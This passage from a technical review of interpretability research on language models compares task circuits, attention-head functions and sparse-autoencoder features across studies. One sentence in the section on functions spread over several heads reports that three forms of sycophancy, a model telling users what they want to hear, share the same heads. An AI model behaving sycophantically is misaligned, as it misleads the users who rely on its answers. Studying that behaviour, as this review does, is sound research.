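They then measured *cross-task faithfulness*, which tests whether one task's circuit is enough to perform another. To test task *B*'s circuit on task *A*, they ran the model on clean prompts from *A*, keeping the clean activations on the edges in *B*'s circuit and replacing those on all other edges with activations from corrupted versions of the same prompts. Like ordinary faithfulness, this measures the share of the gap between the corrupted and clean scores that the circuit recovers, here averaged over prompts. Suppose the clean score is 4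 and the corrupted score is −4, a gap of 8. If *A*'s own circuit scores 2, its faithfulness is 6/8 = 0.75. If *B*'s circuit scores −2, its faithfulness on *A* is 2/8 = 0.25.

The table shows some of the results for Qwen3-8B. "Spelling out" means turning a formula into words without solving it. "First operation" is the question of which part of a formula to calculate first, and "sentence structure" is a similar question about the grammar of a short sentence.

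| Circuit | Sums in digits | Sums in words | Spelling out | First operation | Sentence structure | Verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums in digits | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.04 | −0.01 |
| Sums in words | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.05 | −0.01 |
| Spelling out | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| First operation | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.57 | 0.14 | −0.06 |
| Sentence structure | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.47 | 0.18 | 0.69 | −0.03 |
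| Verb agreement | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.03 | 1.13 |

The circuit found on sums written in words handles sums written in digits as well as the digit circuit does, so vocabulary alone doesn't determine the circuit. Neither arithmetic circuit supports verb agreement at all. The two circuits for analysing structure also fail on each other's tasks, although the researchers made those tasks as similar as possible across the two domains.

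The separation is weaker when the language circuits are tested on arithmetic. The verb-agreement circuit recovers 0.24 on sums written in digits, which is 40 percent of what the arithmetic circuit recovers. All four language circuits score between 0.20 and 0.29 on these sums. One plausible reason is that any circuit of this size includes some edges that help with arithmetic prompts. Kisako and colleagues did not test random sets of edges, which would have shown how much of the 0.24 to expect from an arbitrary circuit.

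The table also doesn't show a single language circuit. The sentence-structure circuit scores −0.03 on verb agreement, no better than the arithmetic circuits, and the verb-agreement circuit scores 0.03 on sentence structure. Transfer between arithmetic and grammar could therefore be low simply because transfer is low between most pairs of tasks. Other pairs give stronger evidence for a language domain. For example, the verb-agreement circuit scores 0.48 on choosing "he" or "she", while the arithmetic circuits score at most 0.03.

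Circuit size also affects transfer. When Kisako and colleagues replaced the fixed 2.5 percent with the smallest circuit that had a faithfulness above 0.85 on its own task, the circuits for spelling out formulas transferred less to other tasks. They suggest that the fixed-size circuits contained edges that were unnecessary for spelling.

Kisako and colleagues' work follows a broader comparison by Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2026). Formal tasks test grammar and word knowledge, while functional tasks use language to do something else, such as reasoning. Kisako and colleagues cite the earlier study as evidence that the two kinds of task need not rely on the same internal representations. They also took three of their four language tasks from it, so the two studies are only partly independent evidence about language.

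### Whether nodes and edges explain the conflict

Li and Subramani compared components, which are the nodes of a circuit, while Kisako and colleagues compared edges. Two circuits can have the same nodes but no edges in common, which gives a node overlap of 1 and an edge overlap of 0. For example, one circuit might send A's output to C and B's to D, while the other sends A's output to D and B's to C.

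Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured both node and edge overlap on the same circuits. They studied five models on five text-judging tasks, such as rating grammar, similarity between two texts, and the quality of a chatbot's answer. For each task, they kept the 200 edges with the largest scores. In Gemma-3-12B, any two circuits shared about half or more of their components, and node overlap was well above edge overlap for every pair of tasks. In the larger Gemma-3-27B and in Qwen2.5-14B, the circuits shared even fewer edges but still largely the same components.

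The choice between nodes and edges can therefore account for much of the difference in overlap. Low edge overlap is weak evidence of separate mechanisms, because the edges found also vary within a single task. When Feldhus and colleagues found circuits on two halves of the same data in Gemma-3-12B, the edge overlap was 22 percent for rating reviews and 26 percent for judging chatbot answers. Random edges overlapped by 0.5 to 7 percent. An overlap of 20 percent between two tasks could be close to the highest the method can detect.

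Partial overlap between circuits could also explain the conflict between the ablation and faithfulness results. Suppose two tasks both need block M1, and each also needs one head of its own. Ablating either circuit removes M1 and breaks both tasks, so the specificity gap is zero. Keeping only the first task's circuit leaves out the second task's head, so the second task fails and cross-task faithfulness is low. Such a model could produce both Li and Subramani's near-zero gap and Kisako and colleagues' low transfer.

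Li and Subramani found specificity among neurons, which are also nodes, so edges are not the only way to reveal the difference. How finely the researcher divides the model seems to matter more than whether the parts are nodes or edges. Removing a whole MLP block disrupts every computation inside it and every connection from it, while removing one neuron or edge leaves the rest intact. A direct test, which none of the three studies ran, would be to ablate individual edges on Li and Subramani's six tasks and calculate the specificity gap.

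A circuit can also be specific to a family of tasks. For each dataset, Feldhus and colleagues asked models for a rating from 1 to 5 and for a verdict such as yes or no. They found a circuit for each format and used the name "latent evaluator" for the part the two circuits shared. They then merged these shared parts across three datasets and ablated the resulting components to see whether the models lost factual knowledge as well as judgement. The table gives accuracy on questions about clinical medicine. The control is the average over three random sets of components of the same size.

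| Model | Intact | Evaluator ablated | Random set ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78% | 48% | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76% | 47% | 22% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 79% | 18% | 56% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 88% | 85% | 63% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 79% | 82% | 80% |

In every model except Gemma-3-12B, removing the evaluator did about as much damage as removing random components, or less. Progressively removing its edges in those four models made the ratings collapse. Feldhus and colleagues conclude that the evaluator is a separate module there. The evidence is strongest in the two larger models, which kept almost all their medical knowledge. In Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy fell by about 30 points, so the evaluator contributes to more than judgement.

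Removing the random sets may also have been unusually harmful. Feldhus and colleagues drew them from the whole model, so they can include early MLP blocks on which everything later depends, while the shared judging circuits lie mostly in the middle and late layers. In Xu's experiments with OLMo, removing random first-layer heads more than halved accuracy on one task, so a control should match the circuit's layers as well as its number of components. The random results for Qwen2.5-14B also had a standard deviation of 31 points across only three draws.

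### Retrieval heads and recall heads

Another way to test specificity is to study attention heads alone, leaving out the MLP blocks that dominate most circuits. *Cognitive Mirrors* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses eight "cognitive functions" as its tasks, including retrieving information from the prompt, recalling stored knowledge, calculating and making decisions. The researchers used GPT-4o to split 570 reasoning questions into 3,402 smaller ones, and human annotators checked which function each required.

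Ma and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the function from the heads' outputs, and selected the heads that contributed most to each prediction. Like any probe, the classifier can detect information that the model doesn't use, so they suppressed the selected heads by multiplying their outputs by a small factor such as 0.001. They then counted how many answers stayed close to the original ones.

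Suppressing the selected heads usually changed more answers than suppressing the same number of random heads. In Llama-3.1-8B, 5 percent of answers to decision questions stayed the same with the selected heads suppressed, compared with 91 percent with random heads suppressed. One exception was calculation in Llama-3.2-3B, where 80 percent of answers stayed the same with the selected heads suppressed, compared with 70 percent with random heads suppressed.

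A random control doesn't show whether heads are specific to one function, so Ma and colleagues tested the retrieval heads and the recall heads on both kinds of question. The table gives the percentage of answers that didn't change.

| Heads suppressed | Llama-3.1-8B, retrieval | Llama-3.1-8B, recall | Qwen3-8B, retrieval | Qwen3-8B, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 84.7 | 83.8 | 75.3 | 53.5 |
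| Retrieval | 8.2 | 33.3 | 38.2 | 57.6 |
| Recall | 75.3 | 38.4 | 71.2 | 30.3 |

In Qwen3-8B, each group of heads mattered mainly to its own function. The specificity gap, which is the result for the other group minus the result for the function's own heads, is 33 points for retrieval and 27 for recall. In Llama-3.1-8B, the gap for retrieval is 67 points, and the recall heads had little effect on retrieval. The gap for recall is −5 points because the retrieval heads mattered slightly more to recall than the recall heads did.

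Even this reversal depends on the choice of score. Ma and colleagues also used COMET, a trained measure of how closely two texts agree in meaning. On recall questions in Llama-3.1-8B, the COMET score was 88 with random heads suppressed, 72 with the retrieval heads suppressed, and 57 with the recall heads suppressed. By this measure, the recall heads mattered more, but the retrieval heads still had a clear effect.

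The two groups may also have differed in size. The number of heads selected in Llama-3.1-8B ranged from 59 for calculation to 139 for inference, and disabling a larger group would tend to hurt performance more on any question. Comparing equal numbers of heads from each group would remove this difference.

The retrieval heads could matter to recall because recall questions also involve finding information in the prompt. Ma and colleagues placed the earlier questions and answers before each new one, so a model might have to look back for a person's name before recalling a fact about them. If so, "retrieval" and "recall" questions would share a step, and the heads would perform it in both. But suppressing the heads would produce the same pattern if they did something different on each kind of question.

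## Deciding whether an attention head has one function or several

If suppressing a head harms two tasks, the head may do something different in each task or the same thing in both. Even if it does the same thing, later components may use its output for different purposes. These three possibilities predict different experimental results.

| Reading | What would favour it |
|---|---|
| One general operation on different content | A single rule, stated in advance, predicts where the head attends and what it writes, even in new contexts |
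| Several unrelated functions | No single rule predicts much, and removing part of the head's output disrupts some contexts but not others |
| A role set by the surrounding circuit | The head responds to its input in the same way, but its effect on the answer depends on which components read its output |

GPT-2 Small's induction heads fit the last row because their output continues a repeated sequence in one task and helps the S-inhibition heads locate a name in indirect object identification (IOI). More than one interpretation can apply to the same head, since a head with two operations may also have readers that use either operation in different ways. Kadem and Zheng draw the related conclusion that if the effect of removing one component depends on whether another is present, importance belongs to the combination rather than to either one.

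### Restricting a head to one operation

To test for a general operation, a researcher can remove everything else the head does and measure what is left:

1. Run the model on general text with and without the head, and sample the contexts where its removal changes the predictions most.
2. State a candidate operation that covers both where the head attends and what it writes.
3. Restrict the head to that operation and measure how much of its effect survives.
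4. Split the head's output into directions, ablate them separately, and check whether they matter in different contexts.

McDougall and colleagues did the first three steps for the copy-suppression head in GPT-2 Small (head 7 in layer 10). They used OpenWebText, a public imitation of the model's training data, and sampled from the 5 percent of predictions where the head had the largest effect. In 80 percent of the sample, at least one earlier token was among the ten most likely next tokens according to the preceding layers, the two tokens the head attended to most, and the ten tokens whose logits the head lowered most.

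The researchers then checked the head's weights for the whole vocabulary, whereas the copying test on the name movers had covered only names. For 84.7 percent of tokens, attending to the token puts it among the ten tokens whose logits the head lowers most. For 95.7 percent, a query built from the prediction of a token matches that token's key better than any other key. The match was much weaker when the researchers built the query from the token's own embedding, which suggests that the head responds to predictions and is not just matching similar vectors.

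The restricted version of the head keeps what the head reads from the 5 percent of earlier tokens that the model most strongly predicts at the current position, and replaces what it reads from the others with an average. From each token it keeps only the part of the output that lowers that token's own logit. After "All's fair in love and", for example, the restricted head can still lower the logit of "love", but reading "love" has no other effect on its output.

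McDougall and colleagues measured the result with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart:

$$\text{effect explained} = 1 - \frac{\overline{D}_{\text{restricted}}}{\overline{D}_{\text{removed}}}$$

Here $\overline{D}$ is the average divergence from the intact model's predictions, measured either with the restricted head or with the head's direct effect replaced by its average. If replacing the direct effect gave 0.010 and restricting the head gave 0.002, the operation would explain 80 percent of the effect.

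Restricting both where the head reads from and what it writes left 76.9 percent of its effect. Restricting only where it reads from left 95.2 percent, while restricting only what it writes left 81.1 percent. The description of the head's attention is therefore nearly complete, and most of the missing effect comes from other things the head writes. In the 1 percent of predictions where removing the head mattered most, the restricted head kept 88.1 percent of its effect. McDougall and colleagues could not explain exactly when the head suppresses a word or how strongly.

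This is good evidence for one main operation, because the description is narrow and the test covers general text. A vague description would make a high score meaningless. For example, "writes something useful" excludes nothing, so the restricted head would be the same as the original head and would score 100 percent.

A head can have a rare second function even when a narrow description of it scores high. Suppose a head performs a common operation on 10 percent of tokens and a rare, unrelated one on 1 percent, and that losing either causes a divergence of 0.1 on the tokens where it applies. Removing the head then causes an average divergence of 0.011 across all tokens. Restricting it to the common operation causes an average of only 0.001, so the effect explained is 91 percent even though the rare operation is gone. To find such cases, a researcher has to check whether the contexts where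 the restricted head fails have something in common.

### Heads that do unrelated things

In 2023, researchers examined a head in a small transformer with four attention layers and no MLP blocks. They took 5,000 prompts from its training data of web text and code, and sorted about 5 million attention patterns, one for each position, into categories. The most common pattern was attention to a few preceding tokens, but many patterns fitted none of the categories, including about 87 percent of those for two common kinds of line break.

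They then wrote code-like prompts for three of the behaviours. At the position where each behaviour occurred, they redirected the head's attention to the marker that begins every text. The table shows how this changed the model's predictions.

| Where the head normally attends | Correct top prediction | Average probability of correct token |
|---|---|---|
| The token after an earlier copy of the current one | 93% → 25% | 0.28 → 0.09 |
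| An earlier line break with deeper indentation | 100% → 4% | 0.55 → 0.11 |
| The previous token | 100% → 80% | 0.87 → 0.40 |

Changing where the head attended at other positions had little effect, so the model was using the head for the behaviour in question. One rule could hardly cover all three behaviours, because attention to the previous token depends on distance and the other two depend on content. However, the researchers changed only the head's attention, and they didn't find out how it implements the behaviours or whether it writes them to different directions.

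In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) examined a head in Claude Haiku 3.5, an Anthropic model. Earlier work had studied this head on one task, tracking the width of a line of text, for which it attends from one line break to the previous one. On general text, it also joins the parts of years and long words. For example, the tokenizer splits 1776 into "1" and "776", and the head attends from "776" to "1".

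The head's responses to line breaks, years and long words could still be one behaviour, because tokens that look different to a reader can produce similar activations. To test this, Luger and colleagues collected the head's queries, keys and outputs for the token pairs where its output was largest. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Line breaks, years and long words formed separate clusters in all three sets.

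The researchers treat the clusters as a source of hypotheses, since a direction with high variance need not affect attention or the output. A stronger test, which they have not done, would be to build three heads that each perform one behaviour and check whether the three together reproduce the original head. Their description of the years behaviour was also incomplete. When they varied the year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986, a limit the examples had not revealed.

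Luger and colleagues also explain why a head can combine functions more easily than a neuron can. A neuron always writes along the same direction, so later components need the outputs of other neurons to distinguish its meanings. A head can write along many directions, so later components can distinguish its functions from its output alone. A polysemantic head is therefore not necessarily evidence of superposition.

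### Ablating directions inside a head

Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, split heads and MLP blocks into directions with singular value decomposition. It rewrites a weight matrix *W* as

$$W = U\Sigma V^\top = \sum_k \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^\top$$

Each term reads from one direction and writes to another, with strength σ. The researchers scaled each term's contribution by a mask between 0 and 1, then trained the masks to turn off as many terms as possible while keeping the model's predictions close to the original. On IOI and two other standard tasks, a small share of the directions was enough to keep the predictions close, and the researchers report that the name movers contain several overlapping subfunctions.

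A task may need only part of a head, but the number of directions in a singular value decomposition of the head's matrices is not the number of functions. Every matrix has such a decomposition, whatever the head does. The decomposition also makes the directions perpendicular, and a network's functions need not be arranged that way. Most importantly, one function can need many directions. A head that copies any word has to write a different vector for each word, so it may use most of its dimensions for a single operation.

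Evidence for separate functions has to come from how the ablations affect different contexts. For the head in Claude Haiku 3.5, removing the directions for years should stop it from joining "776" to "1" but leave line breaks unaffected, and removing the directions for line breaks should disrupt line breaks but not the joining. If removing either set harmed both behaviours, the split would be wrong or the behaviours would share a mechanism.

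### Whether 90 percent of heads have several functions

*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs* (2024) trained SAEs on the outputs of attention layers and used them to study every head in GPT-2 Small. It estimated that at least 90 percent of the heads have several unrelated roles.

The estimate rests on human judgement. An SAE direction for an attention layer has a segment for each head, and the segment's length indicates how strongly that head writes the feature. For each of the 144 heads, an annotator read the ten features with the longest segments and judged whether they belonged together. All ten did for 14 heads, so the other 130, or 90 percent, were counted as having several functions. Eight of those had only one or two features that didn't fit, and counting them as having a single function would lower the figure to 85 percent.

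The choice of description matters more than those eight heads. In one head, all ten features tracked the topic of the text and raised the logits of related words. The annotator counted the head as polysemantic because some of the topics were unrelated, though the description "promotes words that fit the topic" covers all ten features. In another head, each feature copied a different preposition, and the annotator counted the head as a candidate for a single function. Someone who separated the prepositions the way the annotator separated the topics would have called this head polysemantic.

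The method can also miss a function, since a head with ten related features may have an eleventh that is unrelated. It can also mistake one function for several. Luger and colleagues note that each SAE feature writes along only one direction, so the SAE spreads an operation such as copying over many features.

The researchers tested one head by ablation. Its features suggested that it copies whole numbers and completes web addresses, and zeroing it increased the error on both kinds of prompt much more than zeroing other heads in its layer did. This confirms that the head matters to both tasks, but the result would also be possible if the head performed a single operation that both tasks use. The 90 percent figure is best read as the share of heads whose most prominent features one annotator could not fit into a single category.

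A broad description of a head's function can be hard to justify, as a second head in Claude Haiku 3.5 shows. Researchers called it an "answer selection" head because it finds the right option in multiple-choice questions. But none of its strongest examples on general text were multiple-choice questions, and principal component analysis gave one continuous cloud. Luger and colleagues then broke its attention scores into contributions from pairs of features, one at the attending position and one at the attended position. The features differed between multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification and dialogue, but they followed a pattern in which content the model had marked as relevant matched a feature for being about to produce such content.

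The head's weights support grouping these cases together. In the residual stream, the "correct answer" feature and the other features for relevant content are nearly perpendicular, but the head's key weights map them close to each other. The same analysis of the years behaviour found only features about years. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the answer selection head has one function, but they acknowledge that they lack a description of it precise enough to test on every example.

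One way to choose between a broad description and a list of narrow ones is to test both on contexts that weren't used to write either. If the answer selection head has a general function, the broad description should predict what the head does with, say, a table of prices, which the list doesn't mention. If the broad description fits the known cases but predicts nothing new, it adds nothing to the list. Copying passes a test of this kind in some models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports circuits for copying that the researchers found separately in several bands of word frequency. In Pythia 1B, every head they labelled an induction head belonged to the core common to all bands, as did seven of eight in Pythia 410M.

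### Stress tests of disambiguation heads

A description can also overstate what a head does. In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) searched two Pythia models, with 14 million and 410 million parameters, for heads that help the model decide which meaning of an ambiguous word applies, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". They chose as candidates the heads whose attention from the noun to the adjective grew during training as the model got better at separating the meanings.

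In every sentence the adjective came immediately before the noun, so a head that always attends to the previous token would have looked like a disambiguation head. Rivière and Trott used three tests to tell them apart:

- They compared each head's attention to the adjective with its attention to preceding tokens in general.
- They inserted a phrase, as in "friendly sort of lamb".
- They replaced the adjective with a disambiguating verb or noun, as in "He swung the bat".

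The smaller model had two main candidates, both in layer 3. One placed 0.76 of its attention on the adjective, more than it placed on preceding tokens in general. But when the researchers inserted a phrase, it attended mostly to the last word of the phrase. "Attends to the previous token, especially if it is an adjective" therefore describes it better than "disambiguates". The other candidate still attended to the adjective, but neither was reliable for verbs and nouns, which other heads, mostly in layer 6, attended to.

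In the larger model, several heads attended to the disambiguating word in all the tests, which is consistent with a more general operation. But the causal evidence was weaker. Rivière and Trott disabled the query and key weights of the six most robust heads and compared the result with disabling other heads in the same layers. They measured the share of variation in people's ratings of word meanings that the model's representations could explain. In the smaller model, disabling the target heads lowered this share by about 0.03 more than disabling the control heads did. In the larger model, the extra loss averaged about 0.001 across layers, and there was none in the best-performing layer.

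Other heads in the larger model may have compensated for the ablated ones, since it has 384 heads and the smaller model has only 24. The experiment gives good evidence that some heads attend to disambiguating words in varied sentences, but little evidence that the larger model depends on those heads. The researchers measured the ablation effects only on the original sentences, so the results don't show whether these heads matter when the cue is a verb.

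Maka, Semerci and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, distinguish three claims about an attention head. The first is that the head attends to a relation, such as the link between a pronoun and the noun it refers to. The second is that this attention is necessary, so forcing it down to 0.01 harms the translation. The third is that more attention is beneficial, so forcing it up to 0.99 improves the translation. Across four models and 50 linguistic phenomena, they found "general-purpose" heads that improved translation when made to attend to different relations. How much a head normally attended to a relation did not reliably predict this benefit.

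That result suggests that the output of these heads is useful for different kinds of content, but it doesn't show that the models normally use the heads this way. The same reservation applies to the repair of the Colored Objects circuit.

Testing a description on purpose-written sentences can also make it seem to cover more of a head's behavior than it does. Luger and colleagues found a head that seemed to pick out the odd one in a set. They wrote 185 sentences that list five cities as belonging to one country, though one is in another country. In 98 percent of the sentences, the head attended more from the country to the foreign city than to any other city. On general text, many of the head's examples either didn't clearly fit this description or weren't about places at all. The 98 percent is the description's accuracy on one kind of sentence, so it isn't comparable to the 76.9 percent for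 copy suppression, which is a share of a head's effect on general text.

### Heads that look ordinary on general text

General text has the opposite weakness, because a role that appears only in unusual prompts has little effect on an average. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, measure how a head's behaviour in a given context differs from its usual behaviour. At position *j*, a head adds a vector $z_j$ to the residual stream. They use a large corpus to estimate a typical contribution $\hat z_j$, called the mean field, based on how the head usually treats the tokens concerned. The *mean-field deviation*, $z_j - \hat z_j$, is the sum of two parts, one from attending to unusual places and one from reading vectors that the context has changed.

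In a ranking of heads by average deviation, heads known for using information from the prompt came near the top, as did heads that track position or content. A large deviation therefore shows that a head responds to context, but not whether it has one function or several.

A low average also doesn't prove that a head is idle. Suppose one head has a deviation of 1 on every token, and another has 1 on most tokens but 10 on one token in a thousand. Their averages are 1 and 1.009, so they look alike on general text, even if the second head does something important in those rare cases. Researchers therefore also need to measure the deviation on the task itself. Adler and colleagues did this for tasks that a model learns from examples in its prompt. The deviations contained enough information about the task to serve as *function vectors*, which can make a model perform the task on another prompt.

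The procedure above therefore requires prompts from each task in which the head is active, as well as general text. Researchers should report the results for each task alongside the corpus average.

### Functions spread over several heads

All these tests start with one head, but its function may also involve other heads. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* trained transformers on artificial sequences governed by several independent hidden factors, so that it was known exactly how a model should update its estimate of each factor. The model represented the factors in orthogonal subspaces of the residual stream, but the heads did not always follow this division. Some specialised in one factor, some needed other heads to complete the update for a factor, and some contributed to several factors.

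Only the sum of the heads' outputs has to be right. If a position needs one unit of information from the previous token, one head could write 3 units and another −2. Each would look wrong when studied alone, even though their sum is correct. The researchers therefore combine each head's attention with what it writes, and add up the contributions within the part of the residual stream that belongs to one factor. This total can match the theoretical prediction even when the individual attention patterns look meaningless.

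It is unclear how often this happens in language models. Luger and colleagues suspect that some functions are spread over several heads in this way, but they know of no confirmed case in a real language model where the function is hard to see in any one head and clear in the group. There is evidence for a weaker kind of sharing: *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) found that three forms of sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, rely on largely the same heads. Injecting a few directions into the residual stream reproduced one form almost completely, although no head was dedicated to it. A function can therefore have a compact representation even when general-purpose heads compute it.

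If heads are the wrong units, researchers can try to derive better ones from the weights. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, split each weight matrix into a sum of simple pieces, each of which reads from one direction and writes to another:

$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^\top$$

The method resembles singular value decomposition, but the pieces need not be perpendicular, and there can be more of them than the matrix has rows or columns. The pieces are trained to add up to the original weights, with as few as possible needed on any one input. It must also be possible to remove the unneeded pieces in any combination without changing the output much. To enforce this, the method searches for the combination whose removal changes the output most, then trains the pieces to reduce that change. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) applied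 an earlier version to a toy model with a known induction mechanism, and the active pieces appeared largely at the positions where the mechanism requires them.

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. One head looks like a standard previous-token head, but only about 60 percent of its attention goes to the previous token. The decomposition linked the head's preference for recent tokens to one query piece and one key piece, which are necessary at 96.7 and 99.8 percent of tokens, respectively. Both pieces extend across several heads. Ablating the query piece sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them.

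The same query piece also works with a second key piece, which the model needs at 16 percent of tokens, mainly punctuation, brackets and line breaks. Together they direct attention to earlier boundaries in the text, again in most of the layer's heads. The previous-token head therefore has at least two behaviours, and it shares both with other heads in the layer. Ablating the whole head would disrupt both behaviours in that head but not in the others. Removing the shared query piece should also disrupt both, so a researcher who wants to separate them has to intervene on the key pieces.

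The heads that share the preference for recent tokens don't seem to be duplicates. Bushnaq and colleagues compared the parts of the residual stream that the heads read from and found that most pairs overlapped no more than expected by chance, though they describe the evidence as weak. If that is right, the heads attend to the same tokens but collect different information from them. "Attends to the previous token" would then be one function of the layer, while what each head copies from that token would still need a separate description.

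## Checking whether a feature has the same effect wherever it is active

An SAE feature that responds to the same thing in every text can still affect the output differently from one text to the next. Whenever it is active, it adds a multiple of the same direction to the residual stream, but later layers process that direction together with everything else in the stream. Even so, assigning a function to a feature should be easier than assigning one to a head or neuron, because researchers train SAEs to find units with a single meaning.

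Suppose a later neuron computes ReLU(*f* + *g* − 1), where *f* is the feature's activation and *g* is 1 in code and 0 in stories. When *f* = 1 in code, removing the feature reduces the neuron's activation from 1 to 0. In a story, the neuron is inactive with or without the feature. Attention can produce larger differences between texts. If an attention head's query uses the feature to find a word to copy, removing the feature affects whichever word the head would have copied from that text.

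### Features that track inputs and features that shape outputs

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, sampled 100 features from each layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B and gave each feature two scores. Both scores use the 20 tokens that the feature's direction promotes most, found with the same projection as in VocabProj. The *input score* is the share of the feature's top activating tokens that appear among these 20. For the *output score*, the researchers amplify the feature on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and find the highest-ranked of the 20 tokens in the model's prediction. If that token has probability *p* and rank *r* in a vocabulary of size |*V*|, the score is the change in

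$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p$$

caused by the amplification.

One feature in layer 8 activates on "primary" and has an input score of 0.82, but its output score is almost zero. When Arad and colleagues amplified it strongly, the model repeated "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Amplifying it moderately made the model write fluent sentences about hair.

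Features in the first half of each model tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, and features in the last third had the reverse. Few features scored high on both. Features in between scored low on both, but they may still affect the output. The output score counts only the tokens that the feature's own direction promotes, so it misses effects such as the "primary" feature's effect on "school".

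The output score helped to choose features for steering, which means amplifying a feature to push the model's text towards a topic. Discarding features with output scores below 0.1 raised the average steering score from 0.293 to 0.546 in layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, and from 0.387 to 0.470 in layer 31. Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement, but that is relative to lower scores from an earlier study, and the gain over their own unfiltered scores is smaller. The output score comes from a single prompt, so it can't show whether a feature's effect changes with the context.

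### Whether single-token features are necessary

The simplest features respond to one word and its variants. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied such features because it is clear which word each one should affect. For their causal tests, they selected features whose directions closely matched the embedding of one token and no other. They subtracted each feature's contribution from the residual stream wherever the feature was active, and measured the change in that token's logit. As controls, they removed other features with similar average activations.

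Removing single-token features lowered the logit significantly more than removing the controls in 178 of 208 layers, across seven combinations of model and SAE. The way the features were selected could explain part of this difference, since a direction that resembles a token's embedding may also raise that token's logit directly. However, the difference remained significant in eight of nine cases in a further test against features with similarly well-aligned directions.

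Many of the effects were small. Removing features for numbers lowered the logit by 0.52 on average, and removing features for function words such as "the" lowered it by 0.22. For nouns, the average was 0.06, and only 13 percent of the features changed the logit by more than 0.1. "Necessary" is also a strong word for this result, because the researchers measured the logit of "dog" as the next token at positions where the "dog" feature was active, which are mostly occurrences of "dog" itself. The correct next word is rarely another "dog", so a lower logit there doesn't show that the model's predictions got worse.

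In Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-3-1B, removing a feature in the last quarter of the layers usually lowered the token's logit far more than removing one in the first quarter. Removing early features caused 4 to 16 times more total disruption in the layers that followed. Cho and colleagues conclude that early features affect the output through later layers, while late features affect it directly. But in a model with 26 layers, the first quarter has about seven times as many later layers to disrupt as the last quarter, so much of the difference in total disruption could come from counting more layers.

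The choice of SAE also changed the results. Cho and colleagues measured how often a token's rank in the same layer stayed within twice its original value after the removal. A rank that stays in this range suggests that other features carry the same information. In Gemma-3-1B, this happened for 91 percent of features with GemmaScope SAEs and 68 percent with BatchTopK SAEs, so a feature's apparent importance can depend on which SAE the researcher uses. The figure was 96 to 98 percent with LlamaScope SAEs, but those were tested on different models, which could account for some of the difference.

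### Comparing one feature's effects across contexts

Cho and colleagues averaged each feature's effect over all the places where it was active, which hides any variation between them. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, kept the effects separate. Their method, Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis (FEGA), works as follows:

1. Choose a feature and collect up to 64 contexts in which it is active.
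2. In each context, encode the activation with the SAE and decode it again to get a reconstruction.
3. Set the feature's coefficient to zero and decode again to get a second reconstruction without the feature.
4. Run the rest of the model from each reconstruction and subtract the first set of logits from the second.
5. Scale each difference to length 1, so that only its direction matters, and classify the resulting cloud of directions.

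The comparison has to start from the reconstruction because an SAE never reproduces an activation exactly. If *h* is the original activation, $\bar h$ its reconstruction, $z_j$ the feature's coefficient and $d_j$ its direction, then

$$(\bar h - z_j d_j) - h = \underbrace{(\bar h - h)}_{\text{reconstruction error}} - \; z_j d_j$$

Comparing the edited reconstruction with the original activation would measure the SAE's error as well as the effect of removing the feature. Suppose the error lowers a word's logit by 3 and removing the feature lowers it by 1. If the two effects add, the comparison would show a fall of 4. Using the reconstruction in both runs, and removing the feature in only one, leaves only the fall of 1.

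The drawback of using reconstructed activations in both runs is that later layers may process them differently from real ones. Cho and colleagues avoided this by subtracting the feature from the original activation, which also isolates the feature. The two approaches can give different effects because later layers are nonlinear, and a result that holds under both would be more convincing.

To classify a cloud, FEGA first tests whether the effects share one direction. If $v_1, \dots, v_n$ are the scaled effects, it computes their average similarity over all pairs,

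$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \neq k} v_i \cdot v_k$$

and requires a value of at least 0.8. If the cloud fails, FEGA looks for effects that lie along one line but point both ways, then for two to four tight clusters, and then for a cloud that fits into a few dimensions, at most eight. A cloud that is spread over many dimensions without any of these patterns is *diffuse*. Some clouds match none of the definitions and get no class.

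### Features for facts and features for operations

Hoang and colleagues applied FEGA to the residual stream after layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, using three types of SAE with about 65,000 features each. They distinguish *value-like* features, which carry fixed information such as a country, from *pointer-like* features, which support an operation on whatever the prompt contains. They used five tasks to find candidates for each:

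| Task | What the model has to do | ReLU SAE | TopK SAE | Matryoshka SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence copying | Find an earlier copy of a random word pattern and repeat the next word | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Word content | Spot certain words and give the label the prompt assigns to them | 25 | 9 | 14 |
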